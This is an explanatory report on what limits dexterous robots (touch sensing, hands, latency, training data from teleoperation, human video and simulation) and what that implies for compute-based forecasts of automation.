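Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure, including the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the matches and feel with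 the rest of her hand.

In the second part of his argument, Brooks credits machine learning's success with speech, images and text to earlier engineers, who had already found ways to capture and transmit these signals with the important parts intact. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much of a voice a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has a comparable technology for storing and replaying touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

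The match experiment shows that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but the woman did eventually light the match. One of Brooks's readers pointed to a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that the clerk can't do the full range of manual work at normal speed, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag they can't see into. The bag example is convincing, but in many jobs workers can see the objects they handle.

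Brooks also cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of everyday challenges. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported an average success rate of 52% on the challenges the company attempted, which included using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations, and the post mentions no touch sensors. Robots can therefore do such tasks some of the time without touch, but whether they can do them reliably is still open.

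### The teleoperation test

Researchers can check whether hardware is the limit by having a person steer the robot, as in the first section's test. If the person succeeds where the policy failed, the policy is the limit. *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (Eric Jang, 2020) describes a 2008 video in which a PR2, a two-armed robot from Willow Garage, tidied a room under remote control, so the hardware for that job existed long before any policy could do it.

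Three studies measured both people and policies. *TEAR* (2026) tested a system that hands control to a person when the policy struggles, and *Teleopit* (2026) tested a way of steering humanoids. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested robot hands whose fingers move separately.

| Task | Person steering | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, simulated (*TEAR*) | 90% | 60% |
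| Pick and place, real (*TEAR*) | 100% | 50% |
| Put a bottle in a box (*Teleopit*) | 96% | 90% and 95% (two policies) |
| Use a hammer (Li and colleagues) | 67% | 73% |
| Fit a light bulb (Li and colleagues) | 87% | 47% |
| Sweep with a brush (Li and colleagues) | 73% | 40% |

Each figure in the last three rows comes from 15 trials, and the policies did slightly shorter versions of the tasks that left out putting the object back at the end. That may be why the hammer policy seems to beat the person. Still, people did much better in four of the six rows, using the same kind of body.

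Small human corrections can close much of the gap. *SAPS* (2026) combined a person's steering with π0.5's own movements on three tabletop tasks. On average, the combination succeeded 98.3% of the time and finished 116 seconds sooner than π0.5 alone, but only one person took part.

If a person can complete a task by controlling the robot, the robot's body isn't the obstacle, but this doesn't show whether the policy needs more data, more compute or a better algorithm. It also doesn't show whether the robot can physically do tasks the person didn't try. Jang listed several tasks that neither the PR2 nor a simpler home robot could physically do, such as crouching to pick lint off the floor under a table or changing a light bulb while standing on a chair.

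### Where the test misleads

A human operator's failure is harder to interpret. In the *DexDirect* (2026) user study, operators whose wrists were tracked by a camera never managed to erase a whiteboard or type on a keyboard with the robot. The arm might have been unable to do these tasks, or the steering method might have been too clumsy.

Poor results with a robot hand can come from the method used to steer it rather than from the hand itself. Li and colleagues had operators use one five-fingered hand for seven tasks, such as turning a screwdriver and rotating a block within the hand. The operators succeeded in 0 to 6% of trials on average with three existing steering methods, and in 75% with the team's new method.

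Two of the older methods copy the operator's finger positions without accounting for the forces between the fingers and the object. In the new method, the operator indicates where the fingertips and the object should go, and a small learned controller determines how to push the object there. The controller was trained in simulation, so some of the skill comes from that training rather than from the operator. The new method also needs motion capture and separate training for each object.

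Operators are often slow as well. According to The Robot Report, they can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they hesitate and overcorrect, and policies learn these habits. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), folding a towel took 157 to 234 seconds, depending on the steering method.

*Flash ALOHA* (2026) found that a faster way of recording demonstrations also produced better policies than puppeteering, in which a person moves one pair of arms and the robot copies them. Policies trained on puppeteered demonstrations inserted a battery in 55% of trials and took 17.9 seconds. With the new recording method, success rose to 85% and the time fell to 5.7 seconds. Simply speeding up the puppeteered movements cut success to 15 or 30%. An operator's performance is therefore a minimum for what the robot's body can do, and a policy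 may exceed it, as Physical Intelligence's policy did after practising with the Ethernet cable.

An operator's better view can also make the hardware look better than it is. Jang describes a video of a robot taking clothes out of a dryer, though the robot's camera probably couldn't see inside. An operator standing nearby could check that the dryer was empty, but a policy relying on the camera could not. Li and colleagues' brush policy failed to pick up the brush in 8 of 15 trials, which they attribute to its thin handle being hard to locate in camera images. During teleoperation, motion capture had tracked the brush's position.

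### What touch sensors add

Researchers can measure the value of touch by building the same policy with and without it. Three 2026 studies found large differences on tasks that depend on contact.

| Study | Without touch | Full system with touch |
|---|---|---|
| *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) | 59% | 95% |
| *TacPAC* (2026) | 22% | 64% |
| *τ* (2026) | 29% | 71% |

Without touch sensing, the robot in *τ* still grasped and picked up the object every time. It failed later, when it had to use the object against something else. Touch sensing probably helps less in general work than in these tests, because the researchers chose tasks where contact matters.

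Part of the improvement also comes from how the network uses the touch readings. *ForeTac-VLA* first appended touch to the other inputs, which raised success from 59% to 69%. With 80 trials per version, that gain could be due to chance. Success reached 80% when the network could relate touch to the camera images, and 95% when information flowed both ways between touch and vision and the network also predicted future touch readings. A policy with touch can still do worse than one without it. In *TacPAC*'s tests, an older policy with touch succeeded in 22% of trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 36% with cameras alone.

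*VLA-Touch* (2025) found that touch can help a robot choose what to do as well as how to move. The robot could use touch to tell a full cup from an empty one, or to pick the smoother of two sponges for wiping. Removing touch from either planning or movement control cut success at wiping from 12 of 20 trials to 5.

Switching off the touch sensor in a trained policy shows whether that policy depends on touch, but to find out whether a task needs touch, researchers have to train a policy without it. *TacInno* (2026) replaced the touch signal with a constant "no contact" reading and ran each policy 100 times per task. Its own policy's success rate at lifting a can fell from 88% to 0%. Another policy, FTP-1, fell only from 94% to 80% on the can and improved from 61% to 77% at lifting a bottle. *TacInno*'s policy therefore depends on touch, while FTP-1's results show that the task doesn't require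 it.

### What the recording leaves out

Few existing recordings include touch, but *SimpleTouch* (2026) suggests that a robot with touch sensors may not need many. Its policy averaged 77.5% success on six tasks after training on 50 demonstrations of each. The policy had no earlier touch training, but it started from pretrained components, including one that encoded touch images. FTP-1, which had large-scale touch training, scored lower on all six tasks, although it often probed an object before acting, which could help when the contact is uncertain.

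Large touch datasets are also possible. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that RH20T, a public dataset begun in 2021, includes force, sound and touch readings in more than 110,000 robot recordings. Hao-Shu Fang, who leads the project, now wants people to wear sensors during ordinary manual work, which would be faster than teleoperation.

A recording from a handheld gripper can capture every movement and still miss how hard the person pushed. Suppose a person pushes a battery against a spring. The recorded path ends where the battery stops. To reproduce the push, many robot arms need a target slightly beyond that point, because they push harder the further they are from their target. An arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a target one centimetre beyond the stopping point pushes with 5 newtons. If the target is exactly where the battery stopped, the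 arm hardly pushes at all. Teleoperation records both the commanded target and the actual position, so it preserves the distance between them.

*Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) found failures of this kind. A policy trained on handheld recordings could carry a battery well but inserted it against the spring in only 10% of trials. It often lined up a pipe but inserted it in only 13%. Mixing in some teleoperated demonstrations made the pipe results worse. The solution was to use a separate policy, trained on teleoperated data, for the moments of contact. In a task that routes a belt around pulleys, this approach reached 76%, close to the 84% reached when every demonstration was teleoperated in full.

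Better conversion of human recordings may avoid some of that work. *TouchBridge* (2026) uses touch to convert recordings of human hands into robot demonstrations. Policies trained on 60 converted demonstrations per task succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. People could record the hand demonstrations much faster than the teleoperated ones.

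### Strength, wear and price

Some tasks are impossible for a robot because of the size or shape of its gripper, no matter how much data it is trained on. Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt Holson's hardest laundry task, turning a dress shirt right side out and hanging it up, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Its robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

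Strength is another limit. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes estimates that an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, compared with 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, a well-known research model. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two parallel jaws or suction cups.

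The robot maker 1X says this is no longer true. Its *NEO’s Hands* (2026) describes a hand and wrist with 25 independent movements, fingertip forces of up to 45 newtons (about the weight of 4.6 kg), and skin that detects slipping. Robot fingers often have gearboxes in which the motor turns 100 or 200 times for each turn of the joint, and friction in the gears absorbs a light touch before it reaches the motor. In 1X's hand, the motor turns only about 5 to 15 times for each turn of the joint, so a push on the finger also moves the motor, which can measure it. The company says data is now the only barrier to what its robot can do, but it gives no success rates to support this.

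1X reports that its robot's wrist joints lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads. The repair site iFixit lists the life of the robot's tendon drives as 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. If the robot did 1,000 jobs a day with ten grasps each, and each grasp counted as one cycle, the drives would last 200 days at normal load but only ten days at triple load. iFixit lists the replacement time as one day, so wear would be a running cost rather than a barrier.

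Hand prices vary widely with the design. Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak reported in 2023 that LeapHand, a four-fingered research hand that Li and colleagues also used, cost about $2,000 to build. 1X announced its hand without giving a price, but said it can make 10,000 in 2026. Many employers may not need a dexterous hand yet. Agility, which makes a humanoid for warehouses and factories, told Instrumental for its article *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that its customers care more about load capacity and durability than human-like dexterity, and that simpler grippers have suited them best so far.

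### How large a model can react in time

The need to react in time limits the size of a model that runs on the robot. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) treats ten decisions a second as the minimum for real-time control. On Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured 405 milliseconds for the π0.5 policy to produce a chunk of 50 movements. That averages about 8 milliseconds per movement, but an object dropped as the policy began computing would fall about 80 cm before it finished.

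*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives a formula for the shortest possible delay:

minimum delay = sum over the model's parts of the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

The speed of each part of the model depends on whichever is slower, the arithmetic or the movement of data from memory. The Jetson Thor chip can move 273 billion bytes a second, so at the usual two bytes per parameter it can read about 137 billion parameters a second. Even if the arithmetic took no time and the chip read each parameter only once per run, this would limit how large a model could be and still run at a given speed.

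| Decisions per second | Time for each | Fall of a dropped object in that time | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 ms | 20 cm | 27 billion |
| 10 | 100 ms | 5 cm | 14 billion |
| 30 | 33 ms | 5 mm | 4.6 billion |
| 50 | 20 ms | 2 mm | 2.7 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.005 mm | 0.14 billion |

Storing each parameter in one byte would double these size limits, at some risk to accuracy. The practical limit is usually lower, because flow matching runs the action generator several times. Reading π0's 3-billion-parameter backbone once takes 22 milliseconds, and ten passes through its 300-million-parameter action expert take another 22, for a minimum of 44. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives a total of 53 milliseconds for a similar model, close to that minimum.

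Some delays that look like hardware limits are partly due to software. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measured 127 milliseconds for π0.5 on Jetson Thor, less than a third of the time reported in *VLA-HWBench*. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) optimised π0 until it could process all 30 camera images a second, and the robot then caught a falling pen in every trial.

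Battery capacity limits the use of faster chips in robots. The robot in iFixit's listing stores 842 watt-hours and runs for four hours, so it uses about 210 watts on average. Jetson Thor can draw 130 watts, and an RTX 5090, which moves data more than six times as fast, can draw 575. At full power, the RTX 5090 alone would empty the battery in about an hour and a half.

Teams can avoid the limit by running the model on a remote computer, as with the charger robot, or by training a smaller model to copy a larger one. They can also divide the work, so that a large model can take a few tenths of a second to plan while a smaller network handles the contact. *TacPAC*'s system, for example, predicts what the robot should feel as it moves, then uses the actual touch readings to correct the planned movements as the robot carries them out.

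## Can compute be turned into robot data?

NVIDIA hopes to make up for the shortage of robot recordings by using compute to produce artificial ones, according to The Decoder. If this worked fully, a shortage of recorded data would no longer be a separate limit. So far, compute has helped most by converting video of people at work into demonstrations a robot can learn from. It is much less effective at generating realistic contact between objects.

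### The 100,000-year gap

UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gave the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

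Goldberg doesn't show the calculation, but simple assumptions give nearly the same figure. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens of text and each token is three-quarters of a word, it trains on 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would need 89,000 years to finish.

Robot datasets have grown a lot since then. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2, a robot model announced in November 2026, on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of human video within two years, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). The table compares such datasets with Goldberg's 100,000 years, or 877 million hours.

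| Dataset | Hours | Years | How many times larger the target is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's article | about 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation | 23,500 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| GR00T 2, human video | 403,000 | 46 | 2,200 |
| GEN-1, wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 |
| Dyna Robotics, human video | 1 million | 114 | 880 |
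| JD.com, planned human video | 10 million | 1,140 | 88 |

Most of the progress came from leaving the robot out of the recording. With teleoperation alone, the gap has barely closed.

JD.com expects up to 600,000 people to take part, who would need to record only about 17 hours of video each. If each person recorded 1,460 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work, they would reach 877 million hours. The 100,000-year figure therefore reflects how few people were recording in 2025 more than how long the work has to take.

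Reading time is also a strange way to compare text with robot recordings. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens, while an hour of robot recordings contains 2.16 million under the worked example in the second section, most of them patches of camera images. By token count, a robot dataset would need 7 million hours to match 15 trillion tokens of text, only 14 times as many hours as GEN-1's data contains. That count overstates the robot data, because each second of video mostly repeats the one before it. The two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100, and neither measures how much a robot learns from an hour of recordings.

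The target may also be too high. Most robot policies start with a backbone already trained on web data, so they don't need robot data to learn what a cup is. As the second section noted, people become dexterous with far less experience, although today's algorithms probably need more than a person does.

### What an hour of data costs

Hours of data from different sources differ in price and content. The prices below come from the Chinese market, converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

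| Source | Price per hour | What it captures | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $70–140 | Commands and results on a real robot | Robots and operators |
| Handheld grippers | $14–43 | The gripper's path, usually without forces | People and places to record |
| Human video | $14–43 | Hand movements that software must estimate | People and places to record |
| Simulation | Mostly compute and engineering | Exact movements, approximate contact | Accurate physics and varied scenes |
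| Generated video | Mostly compute | Plausible images, inferred movements | Compute and real video to learn from |
| Deployed robots | Low if the robot's work pays for it | Real contact on a real robot | Jobs that robots can already do |

易 found sellers asking 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of teleoperation data and 100 to 300 yuan for an hour of data from portable devices. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives similar figures, but warns that they are only order-of-magnitude estimates from secondary sources. It puts handheld-gripper data at $0.60 to $1.20 per recording. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours contain 2.4 million recordings, or 24 an hour, and at that rate the price would be $14 to $29 an hour.

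At $14 an hour, Goldberg's 877 million hours would cost about $12 billion. Collecting them by teleoperation would cost at least $60 billion and require an enormous fleet of robots. *AoE* (2026) estimates that equipping one person costs over $50,000 for teleoperation, over $2,000 for a headset or motion-capture gloves, and $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper.

Teleoperation also takes more of people's time. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation occupied two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, while one person filming their own hands produced 45 minutes. People also finish tasks faster with their own hands, so the difference in completed demonstrations was larger, with 38 from teleoperation and 214 from filming.

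Some recorded video is unusable. 易 tried a Chinese crowdsourcing platform that advertised up to 45 yuan an hour, recorded half an hour of chores such as wiping a table, and earned less than 10 yuan after the platform rejected part of the video. A seamstress in the same article gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages for wearing a head camera at work. Robotics companies are not the only buyers. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical work, says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

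### Turning video into demonstrations

Goldberg doubted that video would be much use. By his figure, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he thought it extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional movements from flat images and didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Six months later, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported in *EgoScale* that imprecise estimates of movement were already useful. They trained a policy on 20,854 hours of human video, most of it from head cameras in homes, shops and workshops.

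To convert the video into actions, software tracks the camera's path through the room and estimates the position of 21 points on the hand. If the hand appears to move 6 cm forward relative to the camera while the wearer's head moves 4 cm forward, the hand has moved 10 cm through the room, and the policy learns to predict that 10 cm movement. An optimiser then finds the joint angles that bring a robot hand with 22 movable joints closest to the person's finger positions.

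To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video and then on robot demonstrations of five tasks, which included pulling one card from a tight deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The lowest error on held-back human video closely followed this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the average squared error of the predicted movements. D is probably in thousands of hours. The paper defines it as the number of hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, and an average of squares can't be negative. If D is in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 with 1,000 hours to 0.015 with 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. At that rate, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the improvement must slow before then.

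On the robot, the average task score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or nearly 0.10 per doubling of video hours. If the trend continued, the score would reach 1.0 at about 160,000 hours of video, but only for these five tasks. GR00T 2 had far more video than that and averaged 70% progress on 72 other tasks.

More compute couldn't make up for the missing data. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, the error stopped falling or rose again as training continued. The full training run was modest, using 256 NVIDIA GB200 chips and processing about 820 million examples. Under the earlier worked example's assumptions, that is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or one seven-thousandth of 10^26.

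The policy still needed some robot data. For the best results, Zheng and colleagues added a training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded on similar tabletop tasks from matching viewpoints. After that stage, the policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps. Policies that skipped either the human video or the matched stage failed at both tasks.

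The detail of the labels also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements without finger movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

### Can human video replace robot recordings?

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tests more cleanly whether the video itself is responsible. The team increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal increments, while keeping the robot data, the network and the number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks rose with each increment. This is close to the test proposed in the first section, and the result supports the data explanation.

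*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) compared pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video with pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, using the same model and post-training. On new tasks, prediction error kept falling as human video increased, while the benefit of more robot data stalled. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the human video, because the robots mostly repeated scripted tasks at fixed workstations. Equally varied robot data might do as well or better. The size of the advantage is unclear. The abstract appears to credit human video with 24% less error than robot data, but the main text gives 24% for a comparison with no pretraining on either.

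Human demonstrations can also work well in the final stage of training, when a policy learns a particular task. In *HumanEgo* (2026), policies succeeded in 95% of trials after training on 30 minutes of human video, and in 65% after training on 30 minutes of teleoperation. *EgoLoAF* (2026) found similar average scores across four humanoid tasks, 73.1 for human video and 74.4 for teleoperation. The comparison was not quite equal, because the human-video policy also received information about where to hold the objects.

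Karl Pertsch, who helped organise the Open X-Embodiment robot dataset, is more cautious. He told Davison that human data is not a "silver bullet" and that fine control will still need a lot of robot data. The touch results in the previous section support his view.

### Practice in simulation

A simulator can produce exact robot commands, and even contact forces, without a robot. Whether the forces are right is another matter.

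OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's cube hand is the classic example of coping with a simulator's errors. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, using software that varied the cube's size, the friction and many other physical properties between attempts. Whenever the policy succeeded across the current range, the software widened it. A policy that works in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations has a good chance of working in the real world. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them.

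Training one robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube took about 13,000 simulated years, or an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000. The real hand then solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the most scrambled ones. Compute generated this practice, but practicing with a cube doesn't teach a robot to fold towels.

Simulated contact is hard to get right because small errors have large effects. Suppose two fingers each squeeze a 400-gram cup, which weighs about 4 newtons, with a force of 5 newtons. If the simulation uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers can hold 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 newtons, so the cup is secure. If the real cup is a little dusty and the coefficient is 0.3, they can hold only 3 newtons, and the cup will slip. Contact between hard parts is even more sensitive to error. If the force between a plug and a socket rises by 100 newtons per millimetre, a position error of a tenth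 of a millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons.

Soft objects are hard to simulate for a different reason. Six numbers describe the position and angle of a rigid cup, but describing a crumpled towel requires the positions of thousands of points, and its layers stretch and rub against one another. Randomisation also can't supply an effect that the simulator doesn't represent. If every simulated rim is rigid, varying the friction won't teach a policy to handle a plastic rim that bends.

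Skills for handling rigid parts now transfer from simulation to real robots much better than they did in 2019. The InsertAnything policies from the section on precision are one example. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components.

The supply of simulated data is almost unlimited. NVIDIA generated 750,000 synthetic demonstrations for its GR00T N1 model in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. At that speed, 170 systems like NVIDIA's could produce Goldberg's 877 million hours in a year. Adding the synthetic data to real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone, probably a relative gain, such as from 30% to 42%. This comparison doesn't show how many synthetic hours are worth one real hour.

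A team can also generate demonstrations without simulating physics. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) describes a method that starts with a scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. Software tracks how the objects move, adapts their paths to new starting positions and draws a robot making the matching movements. After ten minutes of human work, a single RTX 4090 graphics card produces demonstrations 27 times as fast as a person steering a robot. But because the method doesn't calculate how objects respond to forces, its demonstrations can't teach a policy what happens when a grip begins to slip.

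### Generated video

A video world model can generate scenes without anyone building them in a simulator. *HubEgo-100K* notes that GR00T N1's developers also used such models. They described their training data as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real robot data at the top.

DreamGen, a 2025 method from NVIDIA researchers, turns generated videos into training data. The researchers first fine-tune a video model on recordings of the robot so that it learns how the robot looks and moves. The model then takes a picture of a scene and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and generates a video of the robot following the instruction. The video contains no commands, so a second network, trained on real recordings, estimates them by inferring which movement led from one image to another. The researchers then train the policy on the generated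 images and estimated commands. With this method, a humanoid performed 22 new behaviours, although its teleoperated data covered only picking up and placing objects in one environment.

Most of the new knowledge in this process comes from the video model, which was trained on many thousands of examples of people pouring water, so generation is partly another way of learning from human video. It also passes on the video model's mistakes. If the generated gripper slides through the handle of a jug, the second network will still produce smooth commands for that impossible movement. And since video doesn't show force directly, the policy can't learn how hard to grip from more generated video.

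NVIDIA's choice of training data suggests that the company sees more value in human video than in simulation. GR00T 1.7 trained on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and human video and about 8,000 hours of simulation, according to NVIDIA. For GR00T 2, 易 lists ten times as much data and no simulation. About 92% of that data is human video, and the rest comes from teleoperation and handheld grippers. NVIDIA sells the chips that simulation runs on, so it had good reason to use more simulation if that had worked best.

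Adding the human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on the 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks the robot had never done, the model succeeded in 40% of trials with no demonstrations and in 95% after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record.

### Coding agents in the laboratory

Compute can also save time for the people who run robot experiments. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight AI coding agents a two-armed robot. For each task, people first helped the agents build a tool that checks from camera images and force readings whether an attempt worked, and another that puts the objects back. The agents then worked without human help, reading papers, changing the training code, running trials and copying each other's successful ideas.

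The agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, but a trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. If each try were independent, a robot that succeeded on 40% of tries would reach 99% under this rule. Xiao and colleagues argue, correctly, that recovery from failure matters in real work, but a factory would also care about how long the retries take.

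Adding robots helped less than proportionally.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 hours against 16 |
| Insert pins | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 hours against 5.3 |

With eight robots, the agents spent more time reading each other's work and left their own robots idle for longer. The number of language-model tokens needed to reach a good policy also rose much faster than the time fell. The experiments therefore used more compute and more robot time to get a good policy sooner.

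Success in simulation can mislead. In the same study, Xiao and colleagues found that all three coding agents they compared solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied from trial to trial.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain why self-improvement loops are slower for robots than for software. A bad program wastes some compute and is easy to undo, whereas a bad robot policy uses up robot time, may require someone to reset the scene, and can break a gripper, which undoing the policy won't repair. They also cite evidence that data a robot collects by itself often brings modest gains that level off, and can make the policy worse. One reason may be that a robot practising by itself mostly records more of the grasps it already makes well.

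### Put robots to work first?

Goldberg proposes addressing the gap by collecting data from robots that do paid work. Engineers would build the first versions with conventional methods, such as motion planning and geometry, and use machine learning only where it helps. They would use recordings of the robots' work to improve them, and the robots would gradually take on related tasks. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

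Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of recordings while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is about 193,000 hours, or seven seconds per parcel, and nearly twice as much as Xiaomi's dataset. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. If a few means three, they drop about 0.6% of parcels, a lower failure rate than that of almost any general policy described so far. Pertsch expects the cost of robot data to fall quickly once robots can do paid work, because that work will pay for the recordings.

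About 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 877 million hours in a year. But the results on variety in the third section suggest that if they all sorted parcels, most of those hours would be nearly useless to a robot in a kitchen. Deployed robots also collect data only on jobs they can already do or nearly do, so a fleet can't easily learn tasks far beyond its current abilities by recording its own work.

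Human video already covers sewing, cooking and repairs, but it leaves out forces and the robot's own body. Several studies since Goldberg's article found that video improves real robots' performance even when the movements estimated from it are rough, so the evidence now mostly goes against his doubts about video. His case for real robot data is stronger for contact and reliability, where neither video nor simulation has replaced that data. A company could use both human video and real robot data. 李钟毓, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, recommended to 易 pretraining on human video, then putting the robots to work and training on what they record.

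Goldberg, too, treats his route as compatible with compute. He co-wrote *ENPIRE*, in which the coding agents write a lot of conventional robotics code, including object detection, collision-free motion planning and the routines that reset a scene. If agents can do the same for a new warehouse job, more jobs will be worth automating. Compute would then increase the supply of real robot data by making robots cheaper to deploy.

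## What does this mean for forecasts that measure automation in training compute?

Some forecasters measure progress toward automation in training compute. They assume AI can do more kinds of work as training runs grow, so they estimate how much more compute the remaining work needs and how fast compute is growing. If the main constraint on robots is a lack of recordings to train on or good hands, rather than compute, manual work won't be automated on that schedule.

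### Davidson's distance

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

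An algorithm that needs half the operations doubles effective compute. Each share of tasks becomes automatable once the largest training run reaches some level of effective compute. In Davidson's central scenario, AI with 2020 algorithms can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36. That gap is four powers of ten, though he considers anything from one to eight powers of ten plausible.

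At half a power of ten a year, a distance of four powers of ten takes 8 years to cross. Davidson's fuller model gives about 12 years if people do all the research, and about 5 if AI speeds up research and the economy along the way. When he varied the assumptions in 10,000 simulations, the median was about 3 years. The distance had the second-largest effect on the speed of the transition, after the total compute needed to automate everything.

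His evidence for a distance of four powers of ten has little to do with physical skill. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five, and the relationship between brain size and IQ suggests about two. If some tasks require training on attempts that last months instead of seconds, the distance would be more than five.

### Where manual work comes in

Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, but he defines them broadly. According to a footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's website, they include anything a person could do remotely and anything the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and "deciding what specific actions to take second by second". The definition excludes only the purely physical part that needs a body.

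A robot policy also decides what to do second by second, so dexterous control counts towards the 100%, but the arm and hand don't. If policies stay clumsy because they lack data, AI will not have reached Davidson's endpoint, even if it does all office work better than people. His fuller model includes robot bodies separately, as machines and equipment that do a fixed share of tasks. A shortage of these can limit output, but it doesn't change how much compute AI needs to learn a task.

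Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out data. He suggests a better model might use a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or more data. He also notes that high-quality data, unlike compute, wasn't already doubling every one to three years. Some robot datasets have since grown faster. Generalist AI, for example, roughly doubled its dataset in five months.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model based on a similar idea, but it covers manual tasks as well as cognitive ones. It arranges all of them in a single line from easiest to hardest to automate. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at first, and the share starts to rise at about 10^30.6 effective operations:

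share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (powers of ten gained since then ÷ 5.9)

In this forecast, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do all of them at 10^36.5. The forecast assumes that a bricklayer's tasks differ from an accountant's only in how much compute AI needs to do them.

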